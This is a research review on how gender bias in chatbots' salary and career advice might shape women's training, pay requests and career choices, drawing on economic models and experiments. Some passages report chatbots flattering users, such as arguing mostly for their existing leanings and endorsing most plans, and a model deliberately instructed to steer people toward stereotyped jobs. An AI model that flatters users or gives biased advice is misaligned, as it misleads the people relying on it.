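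1. Each worker has a personal cost, c, of becoming qualified for the better job. It could be the effort of studying hard at school or of developing good work habits. Costs vary between people but have the same distribution in both groups.
2. Each worker decides whether to pay that cost, before meeting an employer.
3. The employer sees the worker's group and a test score between 0 and 1. Qualified workers tend to score higher, but some unqualified workers do well and some qualified ones do badly.
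4. The employer gives the better job to everyone who reaches a standard, s. Promoting a qualified worker brings a profit and promoting an unqualified one brings a loss. The employer sets the standard at the score where the expected profit and loss balance. If the employer thinks that few people in a group are qualified, any given score is weaker evidence, so the group faces a higher standard.
5. A worker who gets the better job gains w compared with having the other one.

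An unqualified worker also has some chance of reaching the standard, so qualifying is worth only the increase in that chance. A worker therefore invests if

c ≤ w × (chance of passing if qualified − chance of passing if unqualified)

The model is in equilibrium when employers believe a certain share of workers is qualified, and the standard they set based on that belief leads exactly that share to invest in skills.

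An invented example shows how two identical groups can end up with different shares of qualified workers. The better job is worth 100 more to a worker, and an employer gains as much from promoting a qualified worker as it loses from promoting an unqualified one. If the employer sets a standard s, a qualified worker fails to reach it with probability s², and an unqualified worker with probability 1 − (1 − s)². The employer's best standard for a group is then 1 minus the share of that group it believes to be qualified. In each group, a fifth of people can qualify at a cost of 20, two fifths at 40, and two fifths at 60.

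| | Group W | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share that employers believe to be qualified | 60% | 20% |
| Standard | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Chance of the better job, if qualified | 84% | 36% |
| Chance of the better job, if unqualified | 36% | 4% |
| Expected gain from qualifying | 48 | 32 |
| Share that qualifies | 60% | 20% |

If qualifying costs 40, a W worker gains a net 8 by doing it and a B worker would lose a net 8. Only the W worker invests, though the two are equally able and both have judged correctly. Employers are right about both groups, so they see no reason to change their beliefs.

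Coate and Loury stress that it would be a mistake to attribute B's lower qualifications to lower ability. They also explain why a single employer can't solve the problem by treating B workers better. Workers decide whether to invest before they know which employer they will meet, so one company's standard barely affects their decision. Yet both workers and employers would be better off if B reached the higher level. The model doesn't predict which group will end up at the lower level. Fang and Moro note that models of this kind mostly explain why inequality persists and leave its origin to be explained by history.

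As the standard rises, the gain from qualifying increases and then falls. It is zero if everyone passes or nobody can, and peaks somewhere between. In the example, it climbs from 32 at a standard of 0.2 to 50 at 0.5, then drops to 32 at 0.8. A worker who expects a tougher standard may therefore invest more or less, depending on how tough the standard already was.

Coate and Loury use this shape to argue that affirmative action could backfire. If employers must promote both groups at the same rate but still believe that fewer B workers are qualified, they may lower the standard for B workers so far that qualifying hardly improves their chances. *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) tested this in a laboratory. Participants readily reached the theory's good outcome, but they invested more than predicted in conditions that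 should have produced the bad one. Carlin and colleagues attribute this to the attraction of certainty, so people may not weigh costs against chances as exactly as the model assumes.

### When the belief comes from an adviser

Coate and Loury's workers know what the better job is worth. Suppose instead that they get this from an adviser, and that employers treat both groups identically. S is the pay a worker expects with a qualification, and U is the pay she expects without it. If qualifying guarantees her the skilled job, she invests when

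c ≤ S − U

The difference S − U is her perceived return to education. (If qualifying raises her chance of getting the skilled job without guaranteeing it, she would multiply S − U by the increase in that chance, as in Coate and Loury's condition.) Actual pay doesn't enter her decision, because she has to decide using what she believes. Bad advice can therefore change her decision even if no employer would treat her unfairly.

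The condition doesn't include the level of pay either. If advice lowers S and U by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same, and so does her decision.

Here is another invented example. Over a career, skilled work pays 160 and unskilled work pays 100, and the cost of training ranges evenly from 0 to 100 across the group. The skill is worth 60, so the 60% of people with costs up to 60 train. An adviser then gives the group figures that are too low:

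| Advice | Expected skilled pay | Expected unskilled pay | Difference | Share who train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 160 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Both figures 5% too low | 152 | 95 | 57 | 57% |
| Both figures too low by 8 | 152 | 92 | 60 | 60% |
| Only skilled pay 5% too low | 152 | 100 | 52 | 52% |
| Only unskilled pay 5% too low | 160 | 95 | 65 | 65% |
| Only skilled pay 5% too low, and workers give the advice a weight of 0.2 | 158.4 | 100 | 58.4 | 58.4% |

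In the last row, workers combine the advice with accurate information from elsewhere, so they expect 0.2 × 152 + 0.8 × 160 = 158.4. The effect on training is a fifth as large as when they fully accept the advice. Experiments are needed to measure how much weight people give to a chatbot's advice.

In three of the rows where workers fully believe the advice, the figure for skilled work is 152, but the share who train ranges from 52% to 60%. An audit that asked only about skilled work would find the same gap in all three. Most pay audits have this limitation because they compare what a model recommends to a man and a woman for the same job. To estimate the effect on training, an auditor would have to ask about pay with and without the qualification for both genders, then compare the difference for men with the difference for women.

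If a model's salary recommendations to women were too low by the same percentage at every skill level, the effect would be modest. A gap of 1%, which is typical of the smaller gaps in the audits, would lower the share who train from 60% to 59.4% if women relied entirely on the advice. If they gave it a weight of 0.2, the share would fall to just under 59.9%, so about one woman in 800 would change her decision. A stereotype that lowered the figures only for skilled jobs would reduce training much more.

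Biased advice changes the decisions of people for whom training was only just worthwhile. When the advice makes skilled pay look 5% too low and workers fully believe it, people with training costs between 52 and 60 decide not to train. Each would have gained between 0 and 8 by training, or 4 on average, but they now earn 100 instead of 160, which lowers the group's average pay from 136 to 131.2. The group therefore earns about 3.5% less than an otherwise identical group that received accurate advice, although both groups earn the same in each job. Most of this gap isn't a loss to the workers, because those who didn't train also avoided the cost of training.

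This result depends heavily on the assumption that costs are evenly spread. If nobody had a cost between 52 and 60, the same advice would change no decisions, and if half the group did, it would change half the group's decisions. An economist would need to know how costs vary to predict the effect of a real gap in advice.

### How a false belief could become a true one

The effects of the adviser's mistake could last longer once employers respond to it. Suppose both groups in the Coate and Loury example start at the higher level, with 60% qualified. An adviser then convinces B workers that the better job is worth only 80 more than the other job, when it is really worth 100 more. At the standard of 0.4, qualifying adds 48 percentage points to a worker's chance of promotion, so qualifying now seems worth 38.4 to B workers. Those with a cost of 40 stop investing, and the share of B workers who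 are qualified drops to 20%. Employers eventually notice and raise the standard for B workers to 0.8.

Suppose the advice is then corrected. The better job is again worth 100 to B workers, but under the new standard, qualifying raises their chance of getting it by only 32 percentage points. The gain from qualifying is 32, so those with a cost of 40 still don't invest. The gap remains even though employers started out unbiased and the advice is no longer biased.

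In this example, an error of 5% or 10% has no effect, because nobody with a cost of 40 drops out until the perceived value of the better job falls below about 83. But these are errors in the difference in pay, and a small error in one salary can cause a large error in the difference. When the adviser in the previous example understated skilled pay by 5%, the difference fell by 13%.

*Complementary Bias* (Craig and Fryer, 2017) presents a model in which workers' pessimism can likewise keep two groups unequal. Workers try to judge whether an employer has made the workplace suitable for people like them, for example by offering flexible hours, while employers try to judge whether workers have trained. Craig and Fryer imagine that American employers gave up discriminatory beliefs as soon as the Civil Rights Act became law in 1964, but that Black workers, after years of discrimination, still expected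 hostility and didn't invest in training. Employers would then have found few qualified Black applicants and become pessimistic again.

They conclude that a policy aimed only at workers or only at employers won't be effective. If that is right, correcting a chatbot wouldn't be enough in an occupation where employers had already adapted to the effects of its advice. Their evidence on policy is only suggestive. Young people in two job-training programmes that also involved employers earned about 30% more than similar people outside them, compared with an average effect of 9.3% for 207 other programmes, but the two programmes could differ from the others in many ways besides employer involvement.

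### Why effort could go either way

The effect on effort is harder to predict than the effect on training. Someone who expects lower hourly pay has less reason to work an extra hour, but she also expects to be poorer, which is a reason to work more. A freelancer who needs $800 a week can earn it in 40 hours at $20 an hour. If she lowers her rate to $19 because a chatbot recommended it, she needs to work just over 42 hours.

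On a fixed salary, an extra hour brings no extra pay, so the effect depends more on how the salary compares with what the worker expected. A woman who expected $90,000 and gets $95,000 might work harder because she feels well treated. If she later learns that her male colleagues get $100,000, she might work less hard.

Effort also depends on the chance of promotion. *Discrimination and Workers' Expectations* (Filippin, 2003) models a case close to the adviser version, because the workers hold the false belief and the employers can be entirely unbiased. Two workers, one from a minority, each choose low, intermediate or high effort. The employer sees what they produce and promotes one of them. Minority workers overestimate how many employers are biased. A biased employer would never promote them however hard they worked, so effort seems less worthwhile, and on average they make less of it.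 Unbiased employers then promote them less often, as the workers would expect if many employers were biased.

A minority worker in Filippin's model can also see results from the whole labour market, but these don't correct her belief because they show only that minority workers get fewer promotions, not how often they would have been promoted with more effort. An individual worker has no incentive to find out, because she thinks the extra effort would probably be wasted. Giving workers a trial period in the better job can break down employers' false beliefs about a group, but it doesn't correct the workers' own beliefs.

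The belief in that model is about bias, whereas a chatbot's salary figure is about pay. A lower figure would discourage effort in the same way if it reduced the gain that workers expected from promotion. It would not have this effect if it made the current job and the promoted job look worse paid by the same amount, because the expected gain would be unchanged.

Overconfidence can also create a gender gap. *Overconfidence and Gender Gaps in Career Outcomes* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2025) presents a model in which overconfident workers exert more effort, win promotion more often and earn higher wages. A chatbot that gave men inflated figures for senior jobs might therefore widen the gender gap even if its advice to women were accurate.

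### When experience corrects the belief

People learn about pay from job advertisements, offers and colleagues as well as from chatbots. A worker who trained as an engineer despite a chatbot's pessimistic pay forecast will soon find out what engineers earn.

Filippin also tested the theory about promotions in a laboratory experiment. As the theory predicted, disadvantaged players who falsely expected discrimination got unequal outcomes at first, but the effect faded in later stages as the players learned the truth. This is a good reason to doubt that false beliefs about pay would last when people can make the same decision repeatedly. Most people, though, choose a degree only once or twice, and they may not discover a mistake until it is expensive to reverse.

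Someone who never enters the field may never discover that the advice was wrong. In the earlier example, suppose an adviser tells a woman with a training cost of 55 that skilled work pays 152 and unskilled work pays 100. She doesn't train. She takes an unskilled job and earns 100, as the adviser said she would, so she has good reason to think the advice was good. A woman with a cost of 40 gets the same advice but trains anyway. She earns 160 and learns that the adviser was wrong, but she had already made the right choice despite the advice.

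Overoptimistic advice is easier to correct. If the adviser had promised 170, some people with costs between 60 and 70 would have trained, been disappointed, and perhaps warned others. Pessimistic advice could last longer because it keeps people away from the jobs where they could have found out it was wrong.

The same problem can occur in a negotiation. A woman who asks for $90,000 and gets it doesn't learn whether the employer would have paid $95,000.

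False beliefs can also pass from one generation to the next. *Bayesian Learning and Gender Segregation* (Breen and Garcia-Penalosa, 2002) models people who aren't sure how likely they are to succeed in different occupations. They update their beliefs by the rules of probability, but they start from beliefs that reflect the different preferences of earlier men and women. As a result, men and women still choose different careers even after their preferences become the same.

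A friend, a teacher or a published pay survey could correct a false belief about pay without anyone having to try the job. Salary figures are easier to check this way than Filippin's hidden bias among employers, which is a reason to expect false beliefs about pay to be less persistent. A friend who asked the same chatbot is less likely to correct the belief. Errors in advice from many different sources tend to cancel out, but a bias in one widely used model would give a whole group of women the same low figure, and they wouldn't discover the bias by comparing figures with each other.

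### A hypothetical feedback loop

Biased advice might also affect later models. If women ask for lower pay because a chatbot recommended it, and employers agree, women's recorded pay falls. Workers and companies report that pay in surveys, on salary websites and in online discussions. Developers train new models on this text, which then learn a slightly stronger association between women and lower pay.

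This is a hypothesis, and every step in it could fail. For example, even if women ended up with lower pay, the differences might be too small to stand out in the training text, or post-training might remove the association.

Simple arithmetic suggests that the feedback loop would have to be strong to matter much. Suppose a model would have a gap of 1% without feedback, and a fraction f of each model's gap returns in the next model. The gap would grow from 1% to (1 + f)%, then to (1 + f + f²)%, and eventually level off at 1/(1 − f)%. In an earlier hypothetical example, an eighth of the gap in advice reached a worker's pay. If 40% of women responded to advice in that way, and the next model reproduced the full resulting pay gap, f would be 0.05 and the gap would level off at about 1.05%. For the gap to double, f would have to be 0.5. The true value of f is probably below 0.05, because the models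 that Nghiem and colleagues tested didn't reproduce real pay gaps in full.

Other routes could strengthen the feedback. People post chatbots' answers online, and a later model could learn from those posts even if nobody accepted a lower salary. Employers could also ask a similar model what to offer. They would then see a woman's low request as normal and have less reason to offer more.

Comparing a model's figures with real pay, as OpenAI did in WorkerBench, wouldn't reveal such a loop, because the lower pay would be real by then. A matched-pair audit could still detect the gap in advice. To test whether feedback had caused part of that gap, researchers could train two copies of a model on texts that are identical except that one has women's salaries reduced by as much as biased advice might lower them, and then compare the copies' recommendations.

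## Do people act on pay information and AI advice?

Data from a hiring platform give a fairly good estimate of how closely employers' offers follow what workers ask for. Experiments on how people use chatbots' advice are newer and at first seem to contradict each other.

### A suggested salary on a hiring platform

The closest evidence comes from Hired.com, an American recruitment site for technology workers. Roussille (2024), in *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality*, studied more than 110,000 of its candidates. Each candidate had to state the base salary they wanted. Companies saw this figure next to the résumé and, before any interview, sent a bid stating the salary they would be willing to pay.

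Women asked for 2.9% less than men with comparable résumés, or $3,830 a year on average. Companies' bids to women were 2.2% lower, but this gap disappeared when Roussille also accounted for what each candidate had asked for. That alone doesn't prove that asking for less causes lower bids, because a weakness that the data don't capture might lead a candidate to ask for less and companies to bid less.

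Better evidence comes from a change to the site in mid-2018. Until then, candidates typed their figure into an empty box. Hired then began to fill the box in advance with the median bid over the past year for people with the same job title, location and experience, and candidates could change it. Hired didn't tell companies about this. Roussille compared San Francisco software engineers before and after the change:

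| Women compared with similar men | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Salary they asked for | 2.9% lower | 0.6% higher |
| Companies' bids | 2.5% lower | 0.3% higher |

The gaps closed because women asked for 3.2% more, while men asked for about the same as before. Women didn't appear to receive fewer bids as a result. Candidates received 4.8 bids on average, and the data make it unlikely that women lost more than about 0.2 of a bid relative to men. The results for final salaries are in the same direction, but they come from only 2,476 hires, too few to be conclusive.

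Roussille also estimated that when the change led candidates to raise their request by 1%, bids rose by about 0.91%. In the hypothetical example of a $5,000 gap in advice, where a woman loses $625 a year, the employer lowers the offer by only half of the drop in her request. With 0.91 instead of a half, she would lose about $1,140. (Bids aren't binding, so final pay may respond less.)

A chatbot's salary recommendation, like Hired's suggestion, gives a worker a single figure just as she decides what to ask for. Candidates on Hired didn't simply accept the suggested median, since their requests didn't cluster there. Roussille's explanation is that women had underestimated what the market paid, and used the median to correct that belief before deciding where they stood relative to it. If people use a chatbot's figure the same way, a figure that is too low could lower their requests even if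 they never copy it.

But Hired showed men and women the same number, which mostly reflected bids to men because over 80% of candidates were male. Seeing that number therefore raised women's requests to the level of men's. The data don't show whether a figure that was too low would have lowered requests by as much. The study also had no control group, although the gap closed abruptly and changes in the mix of men and women on the site don't explain it. Engineers were scarce at the time, which may have made companies unusually willing to pay what candidates asked.

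The format of the information seems to matter a lot. Quartz's *A website had a novel idea to fix the gender pay gap* describes an earlier test in which Hired showed candidates a range of salaries for people like them. Women tended to place themselves in the lower half of the range and men in the upper half, so the gap between the salaries they requested grew. Quartz gives few details, so this test is weaker evidence than Roussille's study. It still raises a concern about chatbots, which may recommend a range, as the models did in the negotiation audit by Born and colleagues. Men and women might ask for different amounts even if a model gave them identical ranges.

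### When beliefs change but behaviour doesn't

Hired's suggestion appeared in the box where people entered their request, so acting on it took no effort. Other experiments gave people information and tested whether they then made a choice that takes more initiative.

Capozza (2024), in *Beliefs about the Gender Gap in Salary Negotiations*, told 1,992 American women that 44% of the male business students in an existing study had negotiated their salary, and asked them to guess the figure for female students. The average guess was 34%. A randomly chosen group then learned that the true figure was 54%. These women then gave higher estimates of the salary that female business students ask for, by about $15,000 on a base of $125,000. But they were no more likely to take a free course on salary negotiation, which about 44% of the other women took.

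Fear of a backlash from employers is a plausible reason. Of the women who didn't get the information, 60% were concerned or very concerned that negotiating would provoke one, and the information did not significantly reduce this concern. Capozza also asked 105 personnel managers about hypothetical candidates, and the managers expected women who negotiated to face worse consequences than men who did.

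Roussille found little sign of such a penalty on Hired. The managers predicted what would happen to someone who chose to start a negotiation, while the companies on Hired made real bids to people the site required to name a figure. A request on a form may well provoke less hostility than a counter-offer in conversation. Whether or not the penalty is real, a woman who expects it might not use a chatbot's figure even if it is accurate and unbiased.

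Capozza's participants learned about business students rather than their own pay, so the experiment may understate how people respond to a personal recommendation. *Gender Differences in Negotiations and Labor Market Outcomes* (Cortés, French and colleagues, 2024) tested information that was more relevant to its recipients. Business students at Boston University who were about to look for work learned how often men and women among their peers negotiated, and how much earnings changed when they did. This had a sizeable effect on whether students intended to negotiate, and the effect persisted in their actual negotiation behaviour. Capozza, however, describes the effect on women's behaviour as limited.

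Capozza also repeated the experiment with a more discouraging, older statistic, in which women negotiated far less than men. After seeing it, participants lowered their estimates of the salaries women want and worried more about backlash. Showing people discouraging information is closer to what a biased chatbot might do, though this information was still about women in general.

### Job seekers in France

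Information can also change behaviour while beliefs stay almost the same. In *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026) ran an experiment with 52,465 people registered with the French public employment service. They used earlier surveys to predict who was too pessimistic about finding work. Some of these people got a message that encouraged them to search harder and aim for better-paid jobs in their own occupation. The message included benchmarks for how much their peers searched and what wages they could attain.

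The message raised reservation wages by 1.9% on average, with the increase concentrated among people whose reservation wage had been below the benchmark. People also spent an average of 0.9 more hours per week searching for work. Those who had started with low reservation wages were 5.3 percentage points more likely to accept a job that paid more than their original minimum.

Yet people's measured beliefs about wages and the value of searching hardly changed. Crépon and colleagues think the benchmark gave people something to aim for without correcting a mistaken belief. If chatbots' advice works this way, it could change what someone asks for or accepts without changing the wage she expects. A study that only surveyed expectations could miss the effect.

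The message combined encouragement with two benchmarks, so the effect can't be attributed to the wage figure alone. The researchers also aimed it at people likely to benefit from a higher figure, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether a low figure would have the opposite effect.

A companion paper, *Biases-Informed Job Search Guidance* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, 2026), estimates what would happen if job seekers' beliefs became accurate, using an economic model fitted to survey data rather than an experiment. In the model, correcting pessimists' beliefs about how often job offers arrive raised their search effort by 34% and their chance of finding work within three months by 1.3 percentage points. The effect on optimists was ambiguous. They searched less because the effort seemed less worthwhile, but they also became willing to accept lower wages, which could get them into work sooner.

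Correcting beliefs about wages mainly led overoptimistic people to lower their reservation wages. Pessimists hardly changed theirs, which were already close to the minimum wage. So even an accurate chatbot would lead some people to expect and accept lower pay. A woman who lowers her expectations after asking a chatbot hasn't necessarily received biased advice. To detect bias, researchers would have to compare her with someone who started with the same beliefs but received the advice the model gives to men.

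### Do people follow a chatbot's advice?

None of these studies involved a chatbot. One of the largest trials that did is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

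Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, but so did 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. The 75.6% figure therefore probably overstates how often a conversation changed what someone did. Among the topics Luettgau and colleagues compared, people followed career advice least often, at 64.8%, compared with 73.0% for health advice. People weren't noticeably less likely to follow advice with serious consequences.

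Giving the model personal details, such as demographics and survey answers, raised the share of participants who said they followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The increase is small, but it matters because the same details could both bias a salary recommendation and make the user more likely to act on it. All these figures are self-reported, and the researchers didn't observe participants' behaviour.

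Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, observed an actual decision, and found no effect. The 572 participants included people who acted as advisers and people who had to decide how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some decided alone, while others first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. People rated the model's advice as much more convincing than the human advice, but the average donations didn't differ significantly:

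| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 |
| Another person | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its results are compatible with the model having lowered donations by up to about £10 or raised them by £1. A donation also depends mostly on a person's values, while a worker who doesn't know what a job pays has more reason to rely on advice.

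Salary audits may also miss how a model's advice changes in conversation. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation with participants, it suggested an average of only £36.70, almost the same as human advisers. It had apparently adapted to what each person wanted. A salary audit asks for a figure in a single message, so the gap it measures might shrink or grow once a user says what she has in mind. If she begins with a low figure, the model might approve it. In this experiment, the model affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

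A larger experiment found that AI advice does change decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people tasks such as investing, forecasting stock prices and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either on their own or after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also made people slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

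This may be consistent with the donation experiment. Maier and colleagues mainly compared average donations, which may stay the same if people who planned to give a lot and people who planned to give little both move toward the middle. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the distance between people with different leanings.

People may also be more likely to follow a model's advice when it is well justified. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when its justification was poor. Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, so a biased salary figure from a chatbot might be more persuasive than the bare number that most audits request.

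### A biased writing assistant

*Contaminated Collaboration* tested whether a model's gender bias passes to the people who use it. The participants were 123 undergraduates at an English-medium university. Most were close to graduating, and 72% were men. Each wrote a career plan for a fictional student based on a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the student's name and pronouns. Participants wrote alone, with a neutral version of Llama 3.3 70B, or with a version instructed to steer men and women toward stereotypical jobs.

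The researchers used a classifier to label each sentence in the finished essays as "agentic" (about goals, independence or achievement) or "communal" (about warmth and cooperation). They then compared the average share of agentic sentences in essays about men and women:

| Help with writing | Agentic share, men minus women |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 percentage points |
| Neutral model | 3.2 points |
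| Biased model | 24.2 points |

The gap was larger with the biased model because participants used less agentic language about women, while their language about men hardly changed. Of the essays written with the biased model's help, 71% recommended an occupation in which the fictional student's gender held more than 60% of the jobs, a significantly higher share than in either of the other groups.

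So people adopted a model's stereotypes in writing that they controlled. But the researchers had deliberately made the model much more biased than it was by default, and they required participants to prompt it at least three times. The participants were also planning someone else's career and had nothing at stake themselves. Someone asking about her own career knows more about her abilities and wishes than a short biography contains, so she might resist the same suggestions.

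### Whether a biased chatbot would widen the gap

The gap in the writing study was smallest when students used the neutral model, smaller even than when they worked alone. People have stereotypes and mistaken beliefs of their own, and a chatbot can replace these with something less biased.

The same could happen with salary requests. Suppose a man and a woman with comparable résumés would otherwise ask for amounts 2.9% apart, as on Hired, and that both give a chatbot's figure half the weight when they decide what to ask for. The gap in their requests would then be the average of 2.9% and the gap in the chatbot's advice:

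| Gap in the chatbot's advice | Gap in requests |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 2.9% |
| None | 1.45% |
| 0.8% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 1.85% |
| 8% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 5.45% |

(The models' gaps come from the audit by Born and colleagues and assume a salary of $200,000.)

On these assumptions, a chatbot narrows the gender gap in requests whenever the gender gap in its advice is below 2.9%, however much weight people give that advice. Many of the average gender gaps in the audits are smaller than that. A slightly biased chatbot could therefore leave women better off than no chatbot, but worse off than an unbiased one. The result could change if women and men trusted the advice to different degrees, or if the chatbot replaced a better source, such as a published pay survey.

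### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given people the unequal advice found in audits and then tracked what they asked for and received. Born and colleagues didn't study users' responses either. There is little direct evidence on how salary negotiations unfold in practice, even without chatbots, as Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025) point out.

A third of the 2,131 adults in a survey reported by HR Dive, a trade publication, had asked AI about their pay or how to negotiate, so biased advice could affect many people. Among those who had asked for career or pay advice, 43% thought their race, gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation had influenced the answer. The survey doesn't show whether these people gave the advice less weight.

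Researchers could run the missing experiment without giving anyone worse advice than chatbots already give. They could recruit women who are about to negotiate a salary and randomly give each one either the model's usual advice to a woman or the advice it gives to an otherwise identical man. They would then record what each woman expected to earn, what she asked for and what the employer offered.

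The number of participants needed would depend heavily on the model. Suppose comparable women's requests have a standard deviation of 15%, and women change their requests by half of any difference in advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of an 8% gap in advice, the researchers would need about 225 women in each group. For a 0.8% gap, they would need about 22,500. Measuring the effect on final pay would require more participants, because many would not get an offer.

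## Do expectations change education and effort?

A person can change a salary request in seconds, but staying in school or switching degrees takes years, so experiments on education need a long follow-up. Experiments on effort need an employer's records. The best experiments on both measured how people responded to interviewers, teachers, professionals and managers, and none involved a chatbot.

### Telling boys what schooling pays

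In the theory of investment in skills, people compare the pay they expect with and without a qualification. Jensen (2010), in *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling*, tested this with 2,250 boys in the Dominican Republic, 15 from each of 150 schools. The boys were about 14 and in their last year of compulsory schooling. In the country, 25% to 30% of young people finished secondary school.

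Men in their thirties who had finished secondary school earned 1,299 pesos (41%) more a month than men who had stopped after primary school. The boys expected a difference of only 329 pesos, and 42% of them expected none.

At a random half of the schools, the interviewer ended by reading out what men with each level of schooling earned, and repeated the main figures. Jensen asked the boys about their expectations again four to six months later:

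| Monthly pay at age 30 to 40, in pesos | Expected before | Figure they heard | Expected later | Change relative to boys who heard nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school only | 3,484 | 3,200 | 3,230 | −284 |
| Secondary school | 3,806 | 4,500 | 3,995 | +82 |
| Difference | 322 | 1,300 | 765 | +366 |

The boys accepted the bad news almost completely. They had been too optimistic about pay without secondary school, and on average their expectations fell to nearly the figure they had heard. They were much less willing to believe the good news, closing only about 12% of the distance to the higher figure. Most of the experiments on salary requests gave people encouraging information, so this is useful evidence that people may also believe a discouraging number. (It may have been easy to believe, though, that leaving school early pays badly.)

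Over the next four years, boys at the schools that got the information completed 0.20 more years of schooling on average. They were about 4 percentage points more likely to return to school the next year, a difference that was only marginally significant. They were also about 2 percentage points more likely to finish secondary school, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Schooling changed much less than beliefs did. The perceived return to schooling was 83% higher than in the control group, while total schooling rose by about 2%, or 11% counting only the years after the compulsory eight.

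The whole effect came from the better-off half of the boys, who gained 0.33 years of schooling. The poorer half gained 0.04 years, which is indistinguishable from zero, although their perceived return had risen by nearly as much. Jensen's main explanation is that poor families couldn't afford more schooling even when they wanted it. Another possibility is that the poorer boys started with lower perceived returns, so a similar increase convinced fewer of them that staying in school was worthwhile. Jensen didn't design the experiment around this comparison, so it is less reliable than the overall result.

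The study doesn't include girls. In focus groups, most girls wouldn't estimate their future earnings because they thought they would never have a job.

Information about pay can also have little effect because people already know it. Jensen cites several studies in which American students had a fairly accurate idea of what college pays. Berry and Coffman (2012), who contrast their results with Jensen's, found that people judged the relation between schooling and wages quite accurately but greatly underestimated how much education improves the chance of having a job. Conlon (2023) found that 65% of American students planning to major in art expected to become artists, but only 17% of art majors work as artists. A model that gave everyone accurate salary figures could still mislead them about which job they are likely to get.

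### Choosing a degree subject

*Determinants of College Major Choice* (Wiswall and Zafar, 2011) reports a similar experiment with 488 students at New York University. The students estimated what they would earn at 30 with a degree in each of several fields, and how likely they were to graduate in each. They then saw the actual average earnings of American graduates and answered again.

Many of the students' beliefs about average pay were far off. For example, they overestimated what women with economics or business degrees earn by 31% on average. After seeing the correct figures, they changed their own expected earnings by 25.5% to 43% on average, depending on the field, some upward and others downward. But these changes were only weakly related to their errors. For every 1% by which a student had been wrong about the average, the student's own expected earnings moved about 0.08% in the direction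 of the correction. This weak response may be rational, because students at a selective university have reason to think a national average doesn't describe them.

The link from expected earnings to choice of field was also weak. When Wiswall and Zafar compared students with one another, those who expected 1% more from a field had 1.6% higher odds of choosing it over the humanities. This comparison is misleading because students who like a field also tend to expect to do well in it. When they compared each student's answers before and after receiving the information, a 1% rise in expected earnings raised the odds by only 0.15%, which was not statistically significant. Excluding students who had revised their expected earnings by more than $50,000 raised the estimate to about 0.28% and made it significant.

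These effects are small. Suppose a student is equally likely to choose economics or the humanities, and a chatbot convinces her that she would earn 5% less as an economist. At the 0.15% rate, her chance of choosing economics falls from 50% to 49.8%, so about one such student in 500 would change subject. If such students' expectations followed the chatbot's figure only as closely as these students' expectations followed the national averages, about one in 6,600 would change subject.

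In the worked example, where people care only about money, a 5% error in skilled pay cut the share who trained from 60% to 52%. Wiswall and Zafar found that students' tastes mattered far more than expected earnings in their choice of subject. They also found that men had a stronger preference than women for every other field over the humanities, even after accounting for ability and expectations. Beliefs about pay therefore can't explain most of the gender gap in choice of subject, though other kinds of advice might have influenced those preferences when the students were younger.

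The students reported their probabilities within a single survey, and about a third didn't change any of them after seeing the information. Some of the changes seem to have lasted, though. When Wiswall and Zafar surveyed part of the group again in early 2012, nearly two years later, the answers were closer to the ones given after seeing the information than to the original ones.

### Human advisers who treat women and men differently

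Biased advice from chatbots may be replacing advice from people who are also biased. In *Informed Choices*, Gallen and Wasserman (2026) measured how much working professionals' advice depends on a student's gender. They recruited real students to write to about 10,000 people in finance, management consulting, data science and law on a professional networking site. They randomly assigned each professional to a student, supplied the messages, and had every student use the same photo of a university building. The main results come from 76 students and 7,367 professionals.

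About one in ten professionals replied when students asked them about the pros and cons of a career, and male and female students were equally likely to get an answer. But 6.7% of the replies to men mentioned work/life balance, compared with about 15% of the replies to women. Most of these comments were negative. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only about 350 replies and 40 such comments.

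When students asked directly whether work/life balance was a concern, women were 28% more likely than men to get a reply. There was no gender difference in replies to a question about competitive culture.

Language models' negotiation advice is similarly imbalanced. Born and colleagues found that parental leave and childcare support came up mostly in advice to women. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but models don't seem unusual in steering women's attention toward family life.

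The professionals weren't simply giving women what they wanted. In a survey at the same university, women wanted to spend 10% of a conversation with a professional on work/life balance, while men wanted to spend 14%. Gallen and Wasserman also asked about 2,500 American graduates how they would divide 15 minutes of advice to an applicant called either Emily or Ethan. Unlike the real professionals, the graduates gave working hours almost the same time for both applicants when they had no further information. They spent more time on the subject after learning that applicants like Ethan cared a lot about it, but they didn't spend less after learning that applicants like Emily cared little, even though they believed it. Their comments often mentioned children a young woman might have later. Gallen and Wasserman conclude that the motive is partly paternalistic.

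To test whether such advice affects careers, the researchers showed more than 400 undergraduates a description of management consulting. Half read a version that mentioned the long hours, travel and strain on relationships. Women who read this version were nearly 9 percentage points less likely to say they would attend a workshop on getting into consulting, and almost 10 points less likely to choose a top firm over a smaller one with lower pay and shorter hours. Men responded less, especially in their choice of firm.

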